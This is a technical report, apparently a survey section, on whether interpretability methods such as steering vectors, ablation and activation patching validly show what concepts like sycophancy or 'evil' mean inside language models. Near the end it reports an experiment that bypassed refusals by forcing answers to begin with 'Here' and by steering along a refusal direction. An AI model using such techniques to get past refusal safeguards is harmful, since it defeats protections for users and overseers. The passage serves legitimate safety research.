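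The later part of such a sweep can be informative. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) describes a test called downstream rescue, in which a researcher edits the model at one point, leaves that edit in place, and restores a feature further along. The behaviour returns only to the extent that the edit worked through that feature. This test can fail, and it mostly did in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, where rescue was weak for the directions that Che and Li fitted to separate things a model knows about from things it doesn't.

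The drop caused by the ablation is also a real measurement, but its size depends on the method. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then gradually weakened the neurons' signal, and found that zeroing the neurons and setting them to their average were the same intervention at different strengths. Other parts of the model normally counteracted these neurons, but did so less as the signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it went from opposing the correct verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. An ablation can therefore understate what a component contributes, and patching the component back restores 100% of whatever drop the method produced.

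Ablating a direction u, of length one, creates a problem closer to the one with steering. On the same texts, the clean average minus the ablated average is

(average of u·h) × u

This lies exactly along u, random or not, unless the average projection is zero.

Ablating a direction does not necessarily remove the concept. When Jiang deleted a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe did as well as the old one. In a small Mamba model, the original probe scored 0.987 and the new one scored 0.988, so the information was still present along other directions.

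### Steered text read by the clean model

When the clean model reads steered text, its activations no longer contain the added αv. The analyst checks whether the steered replies still project further along v than clean replies do, which the algebra does not guarantee.

Let p(x; α) be the probability that the model writes the text x when steered with strength α, and let f(x) be the projection onto v when the clean model reads x. The average projection of the steered text is

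m(α) = Σ f(x) p(x; α)

where the sum runs over all possible texts up to some maximum length. Since the clean model does the reading, f does not depend on α. Only the probabilities change:

m′(α) = Σ f(x) ∂p(x; α)/∂α

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∂p/∂α = p × ∂log p/∂α. The quantity s(x) = ∂log p(x; α)/∂α at α = 0 is called the score. It is positive for texts that a little steering makes more likely and negative for texts that it makes less likely. Substituting it at α = 0 gives

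m′(0) = Σ f(x) s(x) p(x; 0) = average of f × s over clean text

The average score is zero, because the probabilities must always add up to 1 and any gain for one text is a loss for others. The average of a product is the covariance when one of the two quantities averages zero, so

m′(0) = covariance of f and s over the clean model's text

These steps are standard. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) gives the same derivation for a general probability distribution, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) proves that the score averages to zero. Here the formula means that steered text moves along v, at least initially, if v makes more likely the texts that the clean model already places further along v.

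For example, a model might give a gushing reply with probability 0.25 and a blunt reply with probability 0.75. If the gushing reply has a projection of 2 and the blunt reply has a projection of 0, the average projection is 0.5. If steering near α = 0 raises the probability of the gushing reply at a rate of 0.15 per unit of α, the average projection rises at a rate of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. If v instead makes the blunt reply more likely at the same rate, the average projection falls at a rate of 0.3 and the test fails.

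The second outcome is possible because different parts of the network determine f and s. With v at layer 13, the layers up to 13 determine which texts project strongly onto v when the model reads them, and the later layers determine what the model writes when someone adds v. The two sets of layers may well agree, since training shaped them together, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it. In the multiple-choice results from Panickssery and colleagues, adding the sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer.

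An analyst using stored activations would miss such a failure. If v is a unit vector, the average stored projection at the edited layer is m(α) + α, so its initial slope is 1 plus the covariance. In the example where steering makes the model blunter, the covariance is −0.3, so the slope would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The analyst would see the projections rise and conclude that v had been confirmed, even though the text was moving in the opposite direction.

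A pass on steered text shows that the model uses v consistently when reading and writing, but it doesn't show that v is labelled correctly. A vector for exclamation marks mislabelled "sycophancy" would also pass.

In one simple model, every vector passes. Some language models use the same table of token vectors to read tokens in and to score candidates for the next token. If all the layers in between are removed, adding αv raises the score of a token with vector e by α(v·e), and the projection when the model reads that token back is v·e. The covariance is then the variance of v·e, which can't be negative. A real model has dozens of layers in between, so it need not behave this way, but we still can't assume that arbitrary vectors pass only half the time. Steering with random vectors would show how often they pass.

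The formula also applies only near α = 0. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses larger values in a simplified model where each token belongs to one concept. Let M be a token's average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after contexts that don't. Steering multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM) and rescales the total to 1, so the score at α = 0 is M minus its average. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely. Experiments on eleven language models agreed with the theory's predictions. A small positive slope at α = 0 is therefore not enough to predict what text written at α = 2 will look like.

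Stronger steering also raises the question of how the model produced the text. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed examples in which an intervention produced the behaviour a hypothesis predicted, but through a pathway the network does not normally use.

| Data | Guaranteed in advance | What the researcher learns | Claim still untested |
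|---|---|---|---|
| Activations stored at the edited layer | The difference in means is αv on the same texts; on different texts it also includes noise and differences in content | Whether the code applied the edit correctly | The clean model moves along v when it flatters someone |
| Intact and ablated runs on the same tokens | Patching c back restores the intact output completely | From the patch, whether the code works; from the drop, how much this kind of ablation changes the output | What c does, and whether it produces the sycophancy |
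| Steered text read by the clean model | Nothing about whether the projection rises or falls | Whether adding v produces text that the clean model places further along v | v stands for sycophancy |

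## What steered text carries

A 2026 experiment on an "evil" vector showed that steered text can pass the clean-reading test even when the vector's label is at best half right. The experimenters prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, to answer the same questions once in an evil way and once normally. They took the difference in mean activations at layer 20 as the vector v, then steered the model with v and collected new answers.

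GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, gave these answers an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100. When the unsteered model read them, its activations projected much further along v than they did on normal answers. Under the covariance formula, the opposite projection result was also possible, so it is natural to read the two results together as confirmation that v is the model's direction for evil.

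Next the experimenters turned off the steering and prompted the model for answers that were "dreadful but not evil". Asked how to become powerful, it called power "a grim mirage" in an uncaring cosmos, which is gloomy but doesn't tell anyone to do harm. These answers projected about as far along v as the steered ones, and their average evil score was 18.71.

A dread vector mislabelled "evil" would therefore also have passed the projection test. It might even have produced the 92.89, if a model steered towards dread turns malicious when nothing in the prompt prevents it. The experimenters concluded roughly that v is better described as a dread vector that also induces evil.

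That claim slightly overstates the results. Answers to an "evil but not dreadful" prompt were also well separated from normal text along v, only slightly less than the dreadful ones, and the experimenters call the difference mild evidence. So v probably responds to both evil and dread. The prompt for the dreadful answers may also be a problem, because it mentions evil in order to forbid it. If that instruction stayed in the context while the clean model read the answers, the word "evil" might have raised the projection. A prompt that asked for dread without mentioning evil would settle this.

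The dread most likely came from the original contrastive data. A model told to be evil tends to imitate a brooding film villain, although people who are actually malicious mostly talk like everyone else. The difference in means therefore includes brooding as well as malice. Steering adds both to the new text, and the clean model responds to both when it reads that text, so collecting more steered text would not have separated them.

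The same comparison gave a less clear result for sycophancy. Steered answers scored 89.13 for sycophancy. Answers to a "warm but not sycophantic" prompt separated from normal text along the sycophancy vector in the same way, but still scored 55.37. Perhaps the model can't be very warm without flattering people, or the judge may score warmth as sycophancy. Warmth and sycophancy could plausibly be linked inside a model, since Anthropic (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence what it writes.

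For a third vector, "hallucination", the off-target prompt asked for mystical answers. These answers projected strongly along the vector, but their hallucination score did not fall much. The model typically corrected a false premise and then played along with it. For example, it said that John F. Kennedy never met aliens, then imagined that he had. The judge counted this as hallucination, which is debatable. Projection and trait therefore separate clearly for one vector, partly for another, and not at all for the third unless one rejects the judge's scores.

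### Teaching the model a word for the vector

The experimenters got the idea that the evil vector had something to do with dread from the model, rather than guessing it themselves. They used neologism learning, which teaches a model a new word and then asks it what the word means. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed the technique, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it at length in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

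1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, the vector that the model receives as input wherever the token appears, starts as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word such as "single".
2. Put the token into ordinary prompts, by following a question with a request for "a ___ answer", where the blank is the new word.
3. Pair each prompt x with a response y⁺ that shows the concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't.
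4. Adjust the embedding to make y⁺ more likely and y⁻ less likely, and leave every other weight in the model frozen.
5. Ask the model to describe the word or list synonyms for it.

The training loss in step 4 has two terms. The first falls as the model comes to prefer y⁺ over y⁻. This alone would be risky, because the preference can grow while both responses become less likely. The second term is

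−log σ(β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)])

where p is the probability under the current embedding, p₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This term falls only if y⁺ becomes more likely than it was at the start. Since training changes nothing but the new embedding, the model behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word.

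A model's description of its new word could be wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues check it with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description and see whether the model behaves the same way. They tried this on Gemma-3-4B-IT with seven concepts, training each word on 2,100 examples. For flattery, the new word closed 103% of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the flattering training answers, and a long description of the word closed 100%. The model's first synonym, "unmatched", closed 17%.

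Across the seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap, the long descriptions 83% and the first synonyms 25%. Some descriptions failed badly. For example, one new word that made the model overuse the word "like" closed 103% of the gap, but its description closed only 32%. Some synonyms worked even though they looked wrong. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "a lack answer", the average length dropped from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger model, from 37 sentences to 4.

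In the evil-vector experiment, the experimenters trained one new word on the prompted evil answers used to compute v, and another on the steered model's answers. Qwen described the first word as plain evil. Another language model summarised Qwen's descriptions of the second as something like masochistic existential dread, with evil as a minor theme. The word trained on sycophancy-steered answers mostly meant warmth, and when asked for synonyms, Qwen listed "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels".

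These descriptions may not be meaningful introspection. The model writes them with the new word in its context, so the summarising model may just be picking up on their dreadful style. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with their "like" word, where the summary may have reflected how often Gemma used "like" rather than anything Gemma said about it. This doesn't matter much for the evil vector, because the experimenters used the description only as a hypothesis. They then used the "dreadful but not evil" prompt to test it on text written without the vector or the new word. A later section discusses this design in general.

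Answers written with the dread word had an evil score of 80.21, and projected along v more than two standard deviations further than the steered answers did. The experimenters trained the word on text that already projected strongly along v, so we should expect its answers to do so too, and this shouldn't count as more support for v. It is harder to explain why the answers projected further than the training text. The word trained on prompted answers did not have this effect. The experimenters suspect that steered text, unlike prompted text, contains subtle traces of how the model and the vector interact, but they haven't worked out an explanation.

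They also followed the loop described at the start of this report almost exactly, using the steered answers as positive examples to estimate a second steering vector. Steering with this vector produced about the same trait scores and projections as v, but much less coherent text. However, the procedure would have been just as likely to reproduce v if v represented dread instead of evil. A researcher who stopped here could have reported that the evil vector replicated on new data, and would have had no reason to consider dread.

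The pattern held across random seeds and steering strengths, but only in one small model. All the trait scores come from a single AI judge, and only the size of the gap between 92.89 and 18.71 makes it unlikely that judge error explains the main result. The off-target prompts were also more detailed than the five fairly vague prompts behind the evil vector, so the experimenters warn against drawing conclusions from which set of answers projects furthest, though not from roughly where each set lies. Trained embeddings can also be odd inputs. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training sometimes made their new embeddings unusually long, and tried a penalty to keep the length near 1.

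### Turning an edited representation back into text

Researchers were deriving text from edited representations before anyone trained new words on it, and they did so openly, as a way to find out what an edit does. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, worked with short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and profession. If enc is the function that turns a text s into a vector and f is the edit, the new text is

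s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

They call s′ a string counterfactual. To encode the biography, they run it through the text encoder GTR-base and average the last-layer activations into one vector.

They tried three edits for f. LEACE erases gender by changing the vectors just enough that no linear classifier can predict gender better than by always guessing the more common one. MiMiC changes the vectors of one gender so that their mean and covariance match those of the other. MiMiC+ does the same, then pushes the vectors further along the difference in means, much as steering does.

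The hard part is enc⁻¹, because an encoder can't be run in reverse. Avitan and colleagues trained one model to write a first guess at the text from the target vector alone. A second model, the corrector, takes the guess, the guess's vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. They ran the corrector for 20 rounds.

The shifts mostly worked. Human annotators took 3% of a sample of women's biographies to be about men before MiMiC shifted the vectors towards male, and 82% afterwards. With shifts towards female, the share they read as female rose from 10% to 86%.

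Surprisingly, nearly all the biographies still read as gendered after erasure. Annotators called only 8% of the women's biographies and 4% of the men's unclear, and they read 66% of the women's and 64% of the men's as male. LEACE had worked, in that the gender of the new text hardly depended on the gender of the old one. But the decoder still had to write "he" or "she", and it wrote "he" about two times in three. If someone labeled these texts "no gender", nearly every label would be wrong. The same could easily happen with text from a model after a researcher removes its sycophancy vector. The model still has to respond to the user somehow, and its replies may be no less flattering on average, but flatter different people.

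When Avitan and colleagues shifted the gender of biographies, other details changed too. In doctors' biographies shifted from male to female, "Dr." often became "Ms.", and one paediatrician's certification changed from the American Board of Pediatrics to an academy of nurse practitioners. Shifts towards male made the words "developer" and "managers" more common. MiMiC+ turned a Florida lawyer with a general practice into one specialising in family law and child custody.

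Some of the changes had nothing to do with gender, because inverting even an unedited vector is imperfect. Avitan and colleagues therefore inverted unedited vectors as well, and compared word frequencies in the resulting texts with those in the edited texts. This baseline was useful because inversion alone lowered the biographies' average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 22.62 to 18.17. The edits raised it only slightly from there, to between 18.29 and 19.14.

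It is hard to say whether the remaining changes are side effects. Avitan and colleagues take them as evidence that language models encode gender through subtle cues as well as pronouns. That seems right as a description of what the edit changes. But they fitted the edits to biographies in which women and men have different jobs, and an edit that matches the two groups' averages will change whatever differs between them, including job titles. The nurse practitioner example is therefore good evidence about the edit and the biographies, but much weaker evidence about how the encoder would treat gender if profession were held constant.

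### Holding the randomness fixed

With a model that writes text, there is no need to invert anything, since the edited model can write its own. The method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* reuses the random draws of the original run, and to do so it has to write them out explicitly. At each step, a language model gives every candidate token w a score ℓ(w), called a logit. Suppose we add a random number u(w) to each score and pick the token with the highest total:

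next token = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + u(w)

If the random numbers are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below u is exp(−exp(−u)), this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. All the randomness is in the u values, and a researcher can reuse the same values after editing the model.

For example, suppose "Paris" has a logit of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, and "Rome" has a logit of 1.0 and a random number of 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 1.5, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit raises the logit of "Rome" to 1.5, its total rises to 2.0 and the model still writes "Paris". If the edit raises the logit to 2.2, the total is 2.7 and the model writes "Rome" instead.

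When the sentence already exists, nobody knows which random numbers produced it, and the algorithm has to draw a set that could have done. At each position of the original text:

1. Draw the total of the token that the model actually wrote from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp ℓ(w), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
2. Draw the total of every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, on the condition that it stays below the winner's total.
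3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. What remains is u(w).

The edited model then generates a new text from the same prompt with these values of u, and with fresh ones if it runs past the end of the original. If the edit changes no logits, the model reproduces the original word for word. The first word that differs must differ because of the edit, but later words can also differ because the text before them has changed.

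These counterfactuals depend on an assumption about how tokens are sampled. Other sampling methods give each token the same probability as the Gumbel method does but respond differently to an edit, and no experiment on the model's outputs can tell which method is the real one. The Gumbel method is the only one possible if each token's total is its logit plus independent noise from one shared distribution. Under this method, an edit can replace one token with another only if it makes the new token more likely relative to the original. That is a good reason to use it, but what the edited model would have written is still partly a matter of convention.

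The experiments applied several common edits to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, and used 500 sentences for each edited model. The prompts were the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences. Most of these had no connection with the edit, so a precise edit should have left nearly all the output unchanged. The most precise edit was MEMIT, which rewrites a single fact in the model's weights, but the sentences generated before and after it still differed by 10–15% in normalised edit distance. This measure counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. Steering changed the output more. For example, when Llama 3 was steered to shift its representations from male to female, the location it gave for a species of moth changed from Sri Lanka to New Guinea.

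Results were also mixed on sentences that did concern the edit. One MEMIT edit was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris before the edit, only 54.6% mentioned Rome afterwards, and the rest still placed it in Paris. When the city did change, other details often changed too. In one sentence, the founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

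This is a problem for anyone using the pairs as contrastive data. Although the procedure matches the prompt, the model and even the random draws, nearly half the "Rome" examples in the Louvre case would still be about Paris. A difference in means over such pairs would include popes and dates as well as the city. With sycophancy there is no single word to check, so the problem would be much harder to notice.

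### Training a classifier on steered text

Steered text can still be useful for building something that works on ordinary text, because one can test whether it does. Deshpande and colleagues did this with classifiers for unfaithfulness (contradicting or going beyond a source document), sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity. For each concept, they started from a dataset of good and bad responses and replaced the bad ones with text from OLMo-2-7B, which was either steered or prompted to misbehave. They kept the original good responses, trained Mistral-7B to tell the two classes apart, and tested it on unsteered responses.

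The 28 steered configurations per concept combine four ways of estimating the vector with seven steering strengths. The scores below are AUROCs on the test data.

| Concept | Trained on the original bad responses | On prompted text | On steered text, best of 28 | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 |
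| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 |

These 29 successes, plus 12 from another 24 runs that steered a single layer, make up the 41 out of 136 mentioned earlier. Real examples were better than either kind of synthetic text for all four concepts.

The scores in the "best of 28" column may be inflated, because picking the winner by its test score is a small case of the circular selection described earlier. Deshpande and colleagues also report validation scores, which allow a fairer choice. If we pick the steered configuration with the highest validation score for each concept, sycophancy gets 0.771 on the test data and unfaithfulness about 0.69, both still comfortably above prompting. Hallucination gets 0.988, just below prompting. Steering then beats prompting on two of the four concepts rather than three.

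The test itself isn't circular, because steering was not used to produce the test responses or their labels. A classifier that had learned only to recognise steered text would score about 0.5, since neither class in the test contains steered text.

Something like this seems to have happened in the runs with the strongest steering. With plain difference-in-means vectors for hallucination, raising the strength from 0.4 to 1.0 cut the classifier's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.645. Over the full range of strengths, the AI judge's hallucination scores rose with steering strength (a correlation of 0.77), so the data appeared to improve by that measure even as coherence collapsed (−0.90). For sycophancy and unfaithfulness too, configurations whose text scored higher for the concept tended to produce worse classifiers (correlations of −0.41 and −0.57).

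Loss of diversity is part of the reason. Deshpande and colleagues measured how far a standard compression program could shrink each set of responses, since repetitive text compresses well. In seven of eight combinations of model and concept, stronger steering made the set more repetitive, with correlations as extreme as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the 7B model, where diversity rose. A classifier can use these changes in diversity, and it can also use response length, which drifted mostly downwards in the 7B model and upwards in the 32B one.

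Repetitive text would improve the score on the circular version of the test. The more alike the steered responses are, the less their projections onto v vary, and the more clearly they separate from the clean model's responses. An analyst who looked for v in strongly steered text could therefore get a higher score even though the data are worse.

Deshpande and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the harmonic mean of three scores, which avoids training a classifier for each setting. The scores measure how well the text shows the concept, how coherent it is and how varied it is, and the harmonic mean is low if any one of them is low. Its correlation with the final AUROC was modest when they steered all layers (0.10 to 0.43 for sycophancy and unfaithfulness, depending on the measure of diversity) and stronger in the single-layer runs (0.62 to 0.65).

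The steered text is still connected to the test data, because the 128 pairs behind each vector came from the training half of the same dataset. The steered text may therefore share quirks of that dataset that wouldn't help elsewhere. This limits what can be concluded from the score, but it doesn't make the result circular. Deshpande and colleagues recommend checking such classifiers on a separate collection of real harmful text before relying on them.

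Avitan and colleagues used their rewritten biographies in a similar way, to make a profession classifier treat men and women more equally. They measured the gender gap in how often the classifier recognised someone's true profession, combined over 28 professions. Adding the MiMiC+ biographies to the training data cut this gap from 14.27 to 10.59 percentage points on original biographies and lowered accuracy by 0.66 points. Deleting pronouns and other open signs of gender cut the gap only to 11.22 points. The odd side effects of the edit may have helped, since a rewritten biography with a stereotyped job detail keeps its original profession label.

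Success of this kind is weak evidence about mechanism. A classifier trained on steered text will detect natural sycophancy if the two kinds of text share a feature, which could well be warmth. If sycophantic replies in the test set are usually warmer than honest ones, a vector that only makes the model warmer could still produce useful training data. The classifier's success also doesn't show whether the clean model uses v when it flatters someone, since prompted text trained a decent sycophancy classifier without any vector.

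In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, researchers looked for circuits, small sets of connections inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that are associated with three qualities of a science training question, one of which they call challenge. When they switched off the 250 most important connections in a circuit, the model's new scores for the questions had almost no correlation with the old ones (−0.17 to 0.09), compared with about 0.9 after switching off random connections. The researchers then steered the circuits to write new questions. Training on these questions led to better accuracy and calibration than training on questions produced by prompting.

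They also used the circuits to choose among existing questions, without steering. For each circuit, they trained a model on the 30% of questions that activated it most strongly. The model reached 86.7% accuracy with the circuit for high-challenge questions and 87.0% with the circuit for low-challenge questions, compared with 85.2% for a random 30%. Both circuits were useful for picking data, but if "challenge" were the reason, we would not expect opposite choices to work about equally well.

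## Internal states the clean model never reaches

Even if v does represent sycophancy, a study of the steered model can mislead, because adding v may put the model into internal states that no ordinary input produces. The model may then flatter people through a mechanism that operates only while v is being added. A researcher who traced that mechanism through stored activations would describe the steered model correctly but would be wrong to conclude that the clean model works the same way.

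### Mixing two natural states

An edit can leave the natural region even if every number in it comes from a natural state. Grant and colleagues prove this with activations of only two numbers. Let the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One natural state lies at the right-hand edge, c + (r, 0), and another at the top, c + (0, r). Copying the first number of the first state into the second gives c + (r, r), and by Pythagoras its distance from the centre is

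√(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% further out than any natural state. Each number is ordinary on its own, but the two never occur together.

Swapping coordinate values between natural activations is guaranteed to stay within the natural region only if any natural value of one coordinate can occur with any natural values of the others. If the region also contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Real activations are unlikely to fill a box, so a researcher who patches enough pairs of coordinates should expect to leave the natural region eventually.

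Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move real activations. The first adds the difference between two mean activations. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an activation from a few learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping certain rotated coordinates between two runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. They used the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison sample of natural activations was. This was true even of the autoencoder, which is meant to reproduce the activation unchanged.

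They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. A departure is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore it. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the departure δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh. A departure can also be harmless if a later step depends only on whether a number is positive, and the edit changes the number's size but not its sign.

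Whether a departure from natural states is harmless depends on the claim. A departure that never affects the final output could still invalidate a claim about what an intermediate layer computes. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive on natural states in that context) or if it changes behaviour only in other contexts.

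### The expected answer by a hidden route

Their main example is small enough to work through by hand. A state has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. In the running example, suppose a positive score produces a sycophantic reply and a score of zero produces a blunt one. Two natural states produce sycophantic replies and two produce blunt ones, and the difference in means between these pairs is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

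| State | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sycophantic, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blunt, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt, first, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blunt, second, plus v | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

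Adding v makes both blunt states sycophantic, so the vector works perfectly when judged by its effect on behaviour. In the second state, it works through u₁, which the network also uses for natural sycophancy. In the first, it works only through u₃, which is zero in all four natural states. Someone looking for the source of sycophancy in the steered runs would find u₃ and report a mechanism that the clean network never uses.

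Grant and colleagues check this by moving the steered state to the nearest mixture of the natural sycophantic states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is zero, so the flip disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the flip depended on leaving the natural region. But the check is too coarse for this example. The network doesn't classify (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) as sycophantic, even though it is the average of the two natural sycophantic states. The second steered state, which used an ordinary unit, moves to the same point and also loses its flip. Comparing which units are active, which they also suggest, identifies the problem more precisely.

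The same example shows how an edit can have delayed effects. It also includes a context value and a third possible answer, C, whose score increases with both u₃ and the context. With the context at 0.5, the first steered state still gives the sycophantic answer. At 0.9 it gives C, which none of the four natural states would do at that setting. An experimenter who tested the edit only at 0.5 would not see this, and nobody can test every context.

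### Training edits to stay close

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by changing how DAS learns its rotation. For each edit, they work out which values the hypothesised variables should have afterwards, find natural activations with those values, and average them to get a target t. If ĥ is the edited activation, the extra loss is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

which falls as ĥ gets closer to t in position and direction. They multiply this by a weight and add it to the usual loss, which rewards the expected behaviour. In a 7B language model, a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the edits.

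They then trained a small classifier on artificial activations, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise, and applied a version of the new loss to the meaningful dimensions only. On its own, this loss cut the distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also worked better than the behavioural loss on classes the rotation had not been trained on. Over 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on new classes, so the departures seem to do harm in practice, at least in this artificial setting.

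Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. The method also needs natural activations with known values of the variable, which researchers studying sycophancy or deception lacked when they decided to make data by steering. A simpler precaution is to set features only to values they take on ordinary inputs, as a later section describes for features that concern named entities.

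### No prompt gives the same activation

Steering always moves activations outside the set of reachable states, if "reachable" means that some prompt produces exactly that activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves this starting from the fact that a model with a finite vocabulary and context window has only finitely many possible prompts. At a given layer, those prompts produce isolated points in a continuous space, so nearly all of the space is unreachable.

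To see why steering doesn't produce an activation that the clean model would produce on some prompt, consider a fixed steered run and a fixed candidate prompt. Let g(Θ) be the squared distance between the steered activation and the candidate prompt's natural activation when the model has weights Θ.

1. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series.
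2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with probability zero under any ordinary continuous distribution.
3. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights for which g is above zero, and the proof constructs one for each case.

The result covers random steering vectors. It also covers difference-in-means vectors, but these need a separate argument because they too depend on the weights. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered activations match the clean model's at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

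The theorem assumes that the weights started from a continuous random distribution and were trained for a finite number of steps. For difference-in-means vectors, it also assumes that the prompts in the contrastive data don't all have the same length, and that there is no position at which every prompt in one set has the same token. The paper says both conditions on the prompts hold for all practical datasets, but many chat models begin every prompt with the same token, which violates the second condition as written. The conclusion may well still hold, since the proof needs only one suitable setting of the weights.

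The experiments used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, one steering vector for refusal and one for an "evil" persona, and ten prompts for each. SipIt, an algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations, tests every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the match, and moves on to the next position. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones.

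The search considered only prompts of the original length, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often complied, much as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered activations than they were with no examples.

None of this shows how much steered states differ from natural ones in their effect on the model's later computation. The theorem would also apply to a steering vector a billion times shorter than usual, which would have no noticeable effect. The average of two natural activations would generally match no prompt either. A point that no prompt reaches can be so close to a reachable one that the later layers produce effectively the same output from both, and the paper leaves the question of closeness to future work. The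 theorem also does not account for rounding, although real models store numbers with limited precision. The paper's experiments on a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

The measured distances do not prove that the clean model never reaches the steered states. Steered activations were much further from their nearest match than natural ones were, but a natural activation has an exact match by definition. It would be better to compare the steered distances with the usual distance between the activations of two similar prompts. When the algorithm had to pick the nearest token at each position, however poor the match, it mostly reproduced the original prompt, even under strong steering. This suggests that steering moved the activations off the natural set without moving them towards those of any other prompt.

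One of the paper's tests, on 572 harmful requests, gives better evidence of a practical difference. The researchers forced each model to begin its answer with "Here". In six ordinary models this worked on at least 77% of the requests, compared with at least 98% for steering. A seventh model, trained to resist disturbances to its activations, complied with none of the requests when forced to begin with "Here", but with 91% under steering. In this case, success with steering was a poor guide to what an attacker could do with text, although some other prompt might have worked and the scoring only looked for common refusal phrases.

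### Waking a dormant pathway

Activation patching copies values from real runs, so it may seem safer than adding a vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can go wrong in a similar way when a researcher patches along a direction instead of copying a whole component. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

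x → (x, 0, x) → 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is called dormant because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it were nonzero. All the information goes through the third.

Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying both the first and second units gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1, which correctly suggests that they do nothing. But suppose the researcher patches along the direction halfway between those two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

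- The difference between the hidden states is (4, 0, 4).
- Its projection onto v is 4/√2.
- The patch therefore adds (4/√2) × v = (2, 2, 0).
- The new hidden state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly without changing the unit that normally carries the information. The first unit differs between the runs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the second unit, which no input activates.

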